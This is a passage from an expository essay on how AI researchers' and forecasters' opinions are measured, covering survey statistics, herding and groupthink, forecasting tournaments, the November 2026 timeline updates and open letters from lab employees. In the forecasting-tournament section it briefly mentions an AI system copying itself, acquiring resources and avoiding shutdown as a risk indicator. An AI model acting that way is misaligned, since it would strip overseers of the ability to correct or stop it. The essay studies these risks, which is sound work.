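The results are also older than the article's date suggests. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) describes what is almost certainly the same survey, with the same number of respondents and the same 8% response rate. It ran in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It drew its sample from corresponding authors at American institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Just under half of the respondents worked in computer and information science and 19% in medical sciences, so many probably used AI without developing it. Bao found no differences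 in age, gender or job title between people who answered the first invitation and those who answered later reminders, but this comparison doesn't show whether their opinions differed.

A group of 0.2% is about five people, too few to reliably estimate the group's typical answers from this sample alone, so its existence among scientists is doubtful. The number of groups also depends partly on the analyst's choices. In *Whose AI?*, Bao and colleagues found five groups among the American public, whereas *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) found four, using data from a Pew Research Center panel. Different questions can also produce different groups, so the American public may not have changed between the two studies.

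Latent profile analysis can produce distinct groups even when opinion varies smoothly. The usual version assumes that ratings within each group follow a bell curve. If the population's ratings are lopsided, with many moderate answers and a long tail of alarmed ones, no single bell curve will fit. Adding a second group will improve the fit, which makes the tail look like a separate camp.

Acquiescence can have the same effect. Bao asked how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects, so someone who ticked "likely" every time would be classed as ambivalent. This could explain part of the 40.9%, but probably not most of it, since acquiescence should have affected the public too and only 21.2% of them were ambivalent.

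Analysts can guard against spurious groups by splitting the sample at random and checking whether both halves produce the same groups. They can also compare a model that sorts people into groups with one in which people differ only by degree. If the model without groups fits as well, analysts don't need to divide people into camps.

### Two worldviews among 111 people

Field concludes that AI experts fall into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Members of the first tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also prefer to have AGI sooner. Members of the second tend to expect AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and want more caution. Respondents answered sometime between June 2024, when one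 of the essays they read came out, and the paper's publication in 2025.

Field drew a network of the statements, linking two when the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. With 111 people, chance would rarely produce a correlation that strong, so the links are probably real. But the links connect opinions, and Field did not fit a model with hidden groups, so it takes a further step to conclude that people belong to two groups.

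Correlations between opinions don't by themselves show that most people hold one of two worldviews. If half of a group accepted each of two statements from the same worldview, and the statements were unrelated, 50% of people would accept both or reject both. With a correlation of 0.25, 62.5% would. More than a third of the group would still combine an opinion from one worldview with an opinion from the other. Field's strongest correlations were higher than 0.25, but the same network could come from a population in which most people are somewhere between the two worldviews.

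The averages differ clearly by profession. On a five-point scale, AI safety researchers rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But every average published for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the same fellowship programme in Cambridge. With so few respondents, who may well have discussed these questions together, the average is weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think.

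Contrary to the usual picture, safety researchers were the most inclined to think that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Only 27% of all respondents agreed. If larger surveys found the same pattern, believing in current methods would indicate caution about AI as often as enthusiasm for it.

Field found little consensus on when to build AGI, either between the professions or within them. So although Field reports two coherent worldviews, someone's profession would not be enough to predict when they want AGI.

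### One set of answers or two

Unlike the methods so far, which start from the questions, cultural consensus theory starts from pairs of people. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published it in 1986. They designed it for cases in which an investigator knows neither a culture's correct answers nor who knows them best, as when studying which illnesses the people of a village consider contagious.

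The theory assumes that the group shares one set of answers, that each person knows any given answer with a fixed probability (called their competence), and that people guess when they don't know. For true-or-false questions, two people with competences $D_i$ and $D_j$ should give matching answers to a share

$$M_{ij}=D_iD_j+\frac{1-D_iD_j}{2}$$

of the questions. If their competences are 0.8 and 0.5, they should match on 70%. Turning the formula around gives $2M_{ij}-1=D_iD_j$, which is agreement after subtracting lucky matches.

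An investigator calculates a measure of agreement for every pair of respondents and puts the results in a table, with a row and a column for each person. If the theory holds, a single set of competence scores explains the whole table. The investigator tests this by breaking the table into patterns of agreement and measuring how much each explains, which is called its eigenvalue. Investigators usually conclude that the group shares one set of answers if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the next largest and nobody has a negative competence score. They can then estimate the shared answers, giving more weight to people with high competence.

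For opinions about AI, competence can only mean how close a person's answers are to the group's typical answers. Someone who doesn't want to hurry would get a low competence score in a laboratory where most of the staff do, even if none of their beliefs were wrong.

Investigators could test whether researchers and policy leaders share one set of answers by putting the same thirty or forty statements to both groups. One statement might be that a leading laboratory should never slow down alone, and another that the government should fund larger computing clusters. Each respondent would have to respond to every statement, unlike in the AI Impacts survey.

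The three-to-one rule is surprisingly lenient in this situation. Suppose equal numbers of researchers and policy leaders take part, everyone has the same competence within their own group, and the two groups' typical answers coincide on a share $q$ of the statements. With enough statements, the ratio of the two eigenvalues is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the groups give the same typical answer to 75% of the statements and opposite answers to the other 25%, the ratio is exactly 3. Under the rule, they would then count as sharing a single culture, even if they gave opposite answers to every statement about speed.

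An investigator can also produce this result by adding statements that nobody disputes. If researchers and policy leaders disagree on five of ten statements, the ratio is 1. Adding ten platitudes, such as "AI systems should be reliable", raises $q$ to 75% and the ratio to 3.

Unequal groups make the rule almost useless. With 646 researchers and 111 policy leaders, as in the earlier example, the ratio would be at least about 5.8 under the same assumptions, whatever the policy leaders thought. If their answers were unrelated to the researchers', the analysis would give them competence scores near zero, treating their different opinions as ignorance of the researchers' opinions.

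The theory also assumes that people answer independently. Respondents who copy their colleagues, or who agree with every statement, will match one another more often and make a shared culture look stronger than it is.

A fairer test would include equal numbers from both groups and analyse each group on its own before combining them. If each group passes the rule, investigators can estimate its typical answers and compare the two sets statement by statement. They should also check whether researchers match other researchers more often than they match policy leaders of equal competence. They should choose the statements about scaling and speed beforehand and report those results separately, so that agreement on other statements doesn't mask disagreement on these.

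## Telling herding and groupthink from agreement based on shared evidence

A survey can show that a group agrees without showing why. Suppose that 80% of the staff at a laboratory expect AI to do most of their work within three years. They may all have seen internal results that outsiders haven't, learned to interpret such results from the same few teachers, or copied one another.

The laboratory may also have hired people who already agreed. Suppose half of 1,000 graduates expect fast progress. If 40% of that half join the laboratory and only 10% of the other half do, it will employ 200 people who expect fast progress and 50 who don't. Hiring alone will have produced 80% agreement. The same can happen to a whole field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people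 who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Any of these explanations could account for the gap that Field and colleagues found in 2025 between laboratory researchers and the more sceptical academics. Their interviewees often worried that AI-assisted progress would speed up out of public view. If this has happened, laboratory staff have evidence that academics lack, and some of the gap is justified.

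| Source of agreement | What investigators should see |
|---|---|
| Common evidence | Outsiders who get the same evidence move the same way |
| Common training | People trained elsewhere read the same evidence differently |
| Selection | New recruits already agree on their first day |
| Imitation | People move when they learn what colleagues think, even without new evidence |

### How sensible people can copy one another into error

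In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model in which people who reason well still end up following a crowd. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a similar model the same year and called the result an information cascade.

Suppose eleven researchers all start out thinking that scaling is as likely as not to suffice. Each privately runs an experiment that points to the truth 70% of the time. They then take turns announcing whether they think scaling will suffice, but they don't share their results. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by her own experiment.

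The first two say "yes". The third researcher's experiment points to "no", but she can infer that the first two experiments pointed to "yes". With two experiments against one, the odds in favour of "yes" are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=\frac{7}{3},$$

or a probability of 70%. She says "yes", as she would have done whatever her experiment had shown. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was in. All eleven say "yes", on the strength of two experiments.

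A cascade starts as soon as one answer is two ahead of the other. The chance that it settles on the right answer is $0.7^2/(0.7^2+0.3^2)$, or about 84%. A majority of eleven researchers who judged independently would be right 92% of the time, and a larger independent group would be right more often. Adding people to a cascade doesn't make it more accurate, because the newcomers' experiments never affect what anyone says.

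Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes an experiment that points to "no", then "yes" leads by only one experiment instead of two. The next researcher whose own experiment points to "no" will then find the evidence balanced and say so. A sudden change of opinion across a field may therefore mean that the earlier agreement was based on little evidence.

The model fits AI research only in part. When researchers publish their experiments, others can judge the evidence themselves instead of relying on the researchers' conclusions. But companies can see that a rival is buying more computing power without seeing the results that persuaded it to, which is much closer to the situation in the model.

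### Groupthink belongs to small groups

Pressure to agree is central to groupthink but absent from a cascade. The psychologist Irving Janis set out the theory of groupthink in 1972 after studying cases such as the decision by President Kennedy's advisers to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

Janis thought the main condition for groupthink was a close-knit group whose members valued belonging to it. In his view, the risk was greater if the group was cut off from outside advice, had a leader who pushed a favourite option, lacked a procedure for examining alternatives, or consisted of people with similar backgrounds. Stress increased the risk further, especially when members saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

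Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group can't fail and don't question its morality. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents crudely. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects. Some take it upon themselves to keep unwelcome information from the rest.

Later tests supported only parts of Janis's theory. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leaders pushed their own view proposed fewer solutions and used less of the available information, as the theory predicts, but team cohesion made no difference. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored historians' accounts of government decisions and found that symptoms of groupthink were associated with poor procedures and structure, but not with cohesion or outside threat. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions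 using records that had since become public, and argued that political calculation explained them better than a wish for harmony did.

Janis's theory applies poorly to a whole research field, which has no common leader and makes no joint decisions. A researcher who annoys one group can join another, and she may make her name by proving the majority wrong. Research communities do put pressure on their members, through reviewers and hiring committees for example, but the theory doesn't describe how that pressure works. It applies much better to the dozen or so people at a company who decide whether to train a larger model. Going by the later tests, an investigator studying such a group should ask how the leader ran the discussion and whether anyone had to present an alternative, and pay less attention to how well the members got on.

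### Checking forecasts against what happened

Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati published a statistical test for herding in 2006, using financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings. The test relies on the idea that if a forecaster honestly gives the figure she thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, she should be too high about half the time, whether her figure is higher or lower than other people's.

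Suppose the consensus forecast for an AI system's score on a test is 40%. A forecaster's own best guess is 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but she forecasts 45% to stay closer to the others. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, the score will fall below 45% only about 31% of the time. So among forecasts above the consensus, half should turn out too high if forecasters don't herd, and fewer than half if they do.

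News that surprises everyone could have the same effect, so the test also counts forecasts below the consensus. With $F$ for the forecast, $C$ for the consensus when the forecaster gave it and $A$ for the outcome, the measure is

$$S=\frac{1}{2}\left[P(F>A\mid F>C)+P(F<A\mid F<C)\right].$$

If progress surprises everybody, perhaps only 20% of the forecasts above the consensus will be too high, but 80% of those below it will be too low, so $S$ is still one half. The analysts' $S$ was above one half because they exaggerated their differences from the consensus, which is the opposite of herding.

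Recent AI forecasts show why the second half of the formula matters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. In 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94% by September. Todd's forecast of 23% on a programming test was also well above average, but AI reached 53% a year early.

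These errors look more like a misreading that nearly everyone shared than like herding. The forecasts above the consensus could suggest herding if taken alone, but those below it were further off in the same direction. One explanation, from Todd, is that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's own forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Researchers who had published at top conferences made a far larger error in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054, but it solved one in September 2026.

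To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in $S$ from 50% to 40%, the test would need roughly 190 questions with independent outcomes. Adding forecasters would help little, because they all face the same outcome on each question. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025, but the survey had only eleven questions. The median forecast was too low for the revenue of three leading companies ($16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion) and too high for the score on a software engineering test (88% against 80.9%). People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later, so there was no sign, at least over one year, that excitement had distorted the first group's forecasts.

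The test also assumes that forecasters give their median. According to Todd, *AI 2027* described the scenario its writers thought most likely, and their most likely date was earlier than their median. Dates earlier than the median will tend to prove too early even if nobody is herding.

None of this works for preferences. If a researcher says she wants slower progress, no later event can show that she overshot.

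### Looking for herding without waiting for outcomes

Herding should make answers more alike than independent judgement would. Suppose that 100 forecasters are each typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be off by only one year. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, it will be off by

$$10\sqrt{0.5+\frac{0.5}{100}}\approx7.1$$

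years, which is no better than the average of two independent forecasters. Yet the forecasts will look only slightly more alike, since the typical distance from their average falls from ten years to about seven. An investigator could easily miss this unless she knew how far apart independent forecasts would have been, and nobody knows that for the arrival of human-level AI. Reading the same evidence also correlates people's errors, so even a clear result wouldn't show imitation.

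Experiments are more direct because investigators decide who sees what. In one that Jan Lorenz and colleagues described in 2011, 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions about Switzerland five times in a row. Only some saw the other students' answers between rounds. Those students' answers became more similar and their confidence rose, but their collective estimates did not improve.

Learning from colleagues is often sensible, so a similar experiment with AI researchers would have to allow for that. Investigators could give all respondents the same report on AI progress, then tell a random half what other people had forecast after reading only that report. Those forecasts would give respondents little new evidence, so a large move toward them would suggest herding, though respondents might reasonably think the others had read the report more carefully.

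This also works for preferences about speed. Before asking the 2023 question about the preferred rate of progress, investigators could tell a random half of the sample that more researchers had preferred faster progress than slower progress. With about 360 people in each half, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point shift in the share who want slower progress.

When an experiment isn't possible, a panel survey can show who changed their views after whom. The order alone proves little, because the first person to change may simply have read the news first. Herding is more likely if people change their views after their friends and collaborators do, while others who read the same news at the same time don't. Written explanations also help, because a reader can check whether someone who changed a forecast mentions a new result or only what other people think. Participants in the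 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in its first three waves, according to Murphy and colleagues.

### Months of argument that changed few minds

If AI forecasters readily followed one another, putting people who disagree on the same team for months should narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or extinction risk in general.

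The superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate teams for each group, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts.

The two sides hardly converged, and they disagreed most about AI. Grace and colleagues quote median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The AI experts' median is uncertain because there were so few of them, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 10%.

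One possible explanation was that people had not engaged with the other side's arguments. In the spring of 2023, the institute recruited 22 people with sharply different views for a more intensive study, which it published in 2024. The concerned group gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither side changed its view much. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected even this question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

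The study found little evidence that the two sides disagreed about what would happen in the next few years. They differed about the longer run, and about how much evidence it takes to believe in something unprecedented. The sceptics thought drastic change usually comes slowly, but they gave a 30% chance that AI would have some severely bad effect on humanity within a thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%.

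These people clearly did not herd toward the other side, but they may have herded within their own. The tournament's participants held their first team discussions with people like themselves, and the concerned experts in the later study may have known one another's views for years. The behavior of 22 people chosen because they disagreed is also weak evidence of how easily a typical researcher follows colleagues.

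### The thirteen-year fall between 2022 and 2023

The AI Impacts surveys' forecast date for a 50% chance that machines can do every task moved from 2060 in the summer of 2022 to 2047 in October 2023. It had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

In between, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, thousands of people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments started to discuss regulation. The launch was evidence about what AI could do, but the letters and discussions were mainly evidence about what other people thought of it.

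The other answers help separate herding from agreement based on shared evidence. If researchers had only picked up a general feeling that everything was speeding up, their forecasts for nearly every task should have moved earlier. Of the 32 narrower tasks that the surveys had in common, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was only one year. The median researcher still gave the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, about an even chance of being broadly right.

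The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38% in the same year that famous colleagues warned of such an outcome in open letters. The drop is larger than chance alone would produce, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers were copying their most prominent colleagues.

The pattern favours news over simple imitation but doesn't rule imitation out, because researchers could have copied one another's dates without copying their fears. It is also odd that a year's worth of evidence moved the expected dates for the narrower tasks by one year and the date for the distant milestone by thirteen. One reason may be that people can see how far AI has got with laundry, whereas for "every task" they have little to go on except a general impression, which colleagues and newspapers can influence. But a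 small change in the expected rate of progress also shifts a distant date more than a near one.

Asking the 2022 respondents again in 2023 would have let investigators compare those who had spent the year using new models with those who had mostly read about them.

### The shortened forecasts of November 2026

Several well-known forecasters moved their dates much closer within two weeks in November 2026. On 5 November METR published its findings after three months inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

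The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. On 19 November Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

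In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion on 27 November between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
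|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Its most bullish member gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Likely in 2027, according to every author |
| Patel | Superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Argued for timelines of several decades | Full automation by 2040, as a median |

The case that shared news explains the agreement is strong. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had barely changed their forecast dates in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's report implied. When they kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Anyone could repeat that step without knowing what other forecasters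 thought. But a model that gave the actual outcome so little chance may be wrong in other ways, and the group says it couldn't reach firm conclusions about what went wrong.

The forecasters were also in close contact. The day after the report came out, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who hadn't worked on it, wrote about it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working on significant parts of the essay. People who work through an argument together may learn from it or defer to one another, and an outsider can't easily tell which happened.

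Even if every forecaster reacted sensibly to METR's report, the number who did so adds little to the evidence. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and thinks the report is four times as likely to appear if one is coming that year as if one isn't. Reading the report should raise her estimate to 50%. She then hears that three colleagues read the same report and updated in the same way. If she treats their updates as three more reports of equal strength, she will end up at 98%. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann have found in experiments that many people make this kind of mistake. Forecasters can therefore be responding to real news and also herding, which moves their estimates further than the news supports.

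The AI Futures Project's own methods have a milder version of this problem. Most of them give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on METR's or Anthropic's figures about Anthropic, so an error in those figures would affect several methods at once. Patel's case is somewhat more independent because it also draws on mathematics, where AI had gone in two years from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize Problem.

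In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that many people were correcting an old mistake, and asked whether they had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own progress. Anthropic had reported in September that its AI was leading more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. If such figures were convincing, forecasters should have changed their estimates then. Perhaps they reasonably distrusted a company's account of itself until an outsider checked it, or perhaps they were waiting for one another, in which case the herding came before November and the report ended it. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

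There is little public sign of groupthink. The AI Futures Project asked readers to correct its mistakes, and Patel (2026) spent an episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, going through critics' arguments and called some of them compelling. But the update came from a small team that publishes joint forecasts and wrote it in a hurry because they thought the matter urgent. These circumstances are closer to Janis's conditions for groupthink than anything in the wider field. Only the team's drafts or private forecasts could show whether anyone held back a doubt.

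Erdil's 20% is good evidence that the whole community didn't move to a single view, but his own view may have changed too. His median of 2040 seems earlier than the multi-decade timelines he used to defend, although he may have had a different milestone in mind. The others' definitions also vary, since an AI that can replace a laboratory's researchers might not be better than every expert in every field. Some of the apparent agreement on the next few years may therefore come from comparing dates for different milestones.

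The best way to separate the effect of new information from imitation would have been to collect forecasts in private on 5 November, as soon as people had read the report, and again after they had seen others' reactions. A large initial change from their earlier views would suggest that they were responding to the report, while a large change between the two forecasts would suggest imitation or persuasion. Investigators can still compare people who knew different things beforehand. Anthropic staff who had already seen the internal data had little to learn from METR, so if they brought their dates forward in November as much as everyone else did, the report's contents can't have been the main reason. Investigators could also look at researchers who read the report but have no ties to the forecasters. If they changed their views as much as Patel did, it would be hard to attribute his change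 of mind to his social ties.

### When it helps to follow the crowd

Some conformity is useful in research. People who use the same methods and tests can compare results and build on one another's tools. Researchers would get little done if they reopened every basic question each year. Large models also cost so much that no one could build them if every researcher insisted on a different design.

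Work on how scientists should divide their efforts gives a reason not to take this too far. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches to a problem, exactly one of which can succeed. Everyone agrees that there is a two-thirds chance that scaling is the right approach and a one-third chance that the alternative is. If $n$ people work on the right approach, they solve the problem with probability $1-e^{-n/20}$, so each additional person helps less than the one before. With all 100 on scaling, the chance of solving the problem is about 66%. With the best split, 57 on scaling and 43 on the alternative, it is about 92%.

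The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science encourages researchers to split between approaches by giving the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A newcomer to a crowded approach has little chance of being first, so some researchers will choose the less promising one. He later examined how this incentive can fail and leave too many researchers on one approach. The incentive may be weaker among AI companies, since a company that builds a good model second can still sell it.

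The result depends on diminishing returns. If neither approach could make progress with fewer than 60 people, the split would guarantee failure, and the field would do best to put everyone on scaling. People who want a field to unite and people who want it to spread out therefore disagree in large part about how much an approach gains when more researchers work on it.

Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, goes further in her 2001 book *Social Empiricism*, arguing that a field should settle on one theory only when that theory has all the empirical successes. She thinks disagreement is better for the field as long as each rival theory can explain something the others can't. She has also warned that discussion can suppress dissent, and that a group may do better by combining its members' independent judgements than by talking until they agree.

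In the example with 100 researchers, everyone agreed about which approach was more promising, but 43 of them still had good reason to work on the other one. So a consensus that scaling is the best bet doesn't mean everyone should work on it. Researchers may also choose scaling because it has the jobs and the computing power, so even if nearly everyone works on it, that doesn't show they all think it's the best bet.

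## What open letters, research papers and conduct show

Surveys take months to run, and few reach the staff of the leading laboratories or the people who govern those laboratories. Open letters, press reports, research papers and executives' decisions appear all the time, and many come from these people. But none of these sources is based on a full list of the people whose opinions matter, so each misses some of them and tends to be biased in a particular direction.

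| Source | What it records | What is missing | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Who was willing to sign a text | Opponents and silent supporters | Support looks unanimous |
| Press report based on unnamed staff | What some people told a reporter | Staff who don't talk to reporters | Unhappy staff count for too much |
| Research papers | Work that people could fund and publish | Work that companies keep to themselves | Professional habits look like beliefs |
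| Public statements | What a speaker wants an audience to hear | Private doubts | Views lean toward the speaker's interests |
| Conduct | Choices made under competition | What people would choose if their rivals slowed too | Racing looks like enthusiasm |

### What a count of signatures shows

Employees of several AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" as AI research becomes automated, and asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for doing so. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but a CNN story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

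People who wanted different things signed the same letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Schulman was trying to change what researchers believe about one another, so the letter may have changed the opinions it seems to measure.

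SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. About 86% of the later total had signed by the first evening. The organisers had probably collected most of those names beforehand, so few people are likely to have signed because they saw a long public list. Colleagues may still have persuaded one another in private.

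We cannot turn the count into a share because there is no sound figure for how many people could have signed. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) refers to "verified" signatories, which suggests that someone checked where they worked, but it is unclear which jobs qualified. The signatories include staff of Google and Meta, where most employees do not work on frontier models, as well as people at small laboratories and at OpenAI's foundation.

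Suppose $N$ people were eligible and all 1,324 signatories sincerely agreed with the text. The share who agreed is then at least

$$\frac{1324}{N},$$

which is 26% if 5,000 people were eligible and 7% if 20,000 were. The signatories would be a majority only if fewer than 2,648 people were eligible.

This is the minimum level of support, and the letter doesn't show how much more there might be, because the people who didn't sign include opponents, people who never saw the letter, people who never sign anything and people who thought the request too weak. Willison describes another letter from that month, on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it, but three days later the company said it had never advocated banning such models, so it would have been wrong to interpret its missing signature as support for a ban.

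The floor also depends on people signing freely. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Axios reported Altman saying that his company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer, which made signing safer. But some people may have signed because their chief scientist had, in which case even the floor is too high.

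Employees who signed earlier letters took a greater personal risk. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind demanded the right to warn the public about risks from AI, and six withheld their names. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. A signature on either letter is probably better evidence of conviction than one on a letter the employer supports.

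The letters can't show a trend, because they asked for different things. Anyone could sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which didn't mention pace. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the idea of pausing or slowing "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He now wants AI to advance more slowly because, by his own account, he has changed his view of what extra time would achieve.

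### What a reporter means by "many employees"

Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. She cited "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates".

Two dozen people are enough to establish that the debates took place, particularly since neither company's spokesperson denied it in the replies that Mills published, but not how common the doubts are. In a company of 4,000 people, a reporter could find two dozen doubters whether 1% of the staff (40 people) had doubts or almost everyone did. Some of Mills's sources were outside the companies, and people familiar with a debate don't necessarily share the doubts. Staff who think their employer is reckless also have more reason to call a reporter than staff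 who are content.

Days later, on 2 December, the column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) repeated that "many" employees held this belief but left out the number of sources. According to the column, Amodei had confirmed some of the reporting, namely that Anthropic had postponed releases and delayed training a model, but he had not confirmed how many of his staff had doubts.

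The doubts also concern safety, and people's doubts about safety don't directly show what speed they prefer. Some insiders told Mills that the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. People were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. An employee who favours that could still want research to continue at full speed, with the company's own models doing more of it.

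Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Another insider, Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). If they are right, public statements understate concern among senior staff. But these are second-order beliefs, and language researchers in 2022 were often wrong about what their colleagues thought. Coxon had also just resigned over the issue, so people who shared his fears may have been especially likely to confide in him.

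### What papers reveal about the people who write them

Researchers can look for a field's values in its papers through content analysis, applying the same list of categories to every text and counting the results. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues used this method on 100 highly cited papers from the ICML and NeurIPS conferences of 2008–09 and 2018–19. They read the main non-technical parts sentence by sentence and marked each value that the text presented as a merit.

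"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identified 59 values in 100 highly cited machine learning papers. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, while only 15% explained how the project met a social need and 1% discussed possible harms.

Two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence praises efficiency or performance, so a second person coded 40% of the papers. Counting how often the two agreed would be misleading. If each reader marks a rare value in 10% of papers at random, they will agree on 82% of papers by luck, mostly because neither marks anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

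$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the readers in this example agreed on 93% of papers, kappa would be $(0.93-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or 0.61. Birhane and colleagues also reported 0.61. By convention that counts as substantial agreement, but it leaves room for a good deal of judgement.

Even perfect coding of papers would show only how authors justify their work, which may differ from what they value. Most researchers Michael and colleagues surveyed thought their field focused too much on benchmarks, but many presumably still reported benchmark scores in their own papers because reviewers expect them. Similarly, if a paper doesn't discuss harm, that is weak evidence that its authors weren't worried about any.

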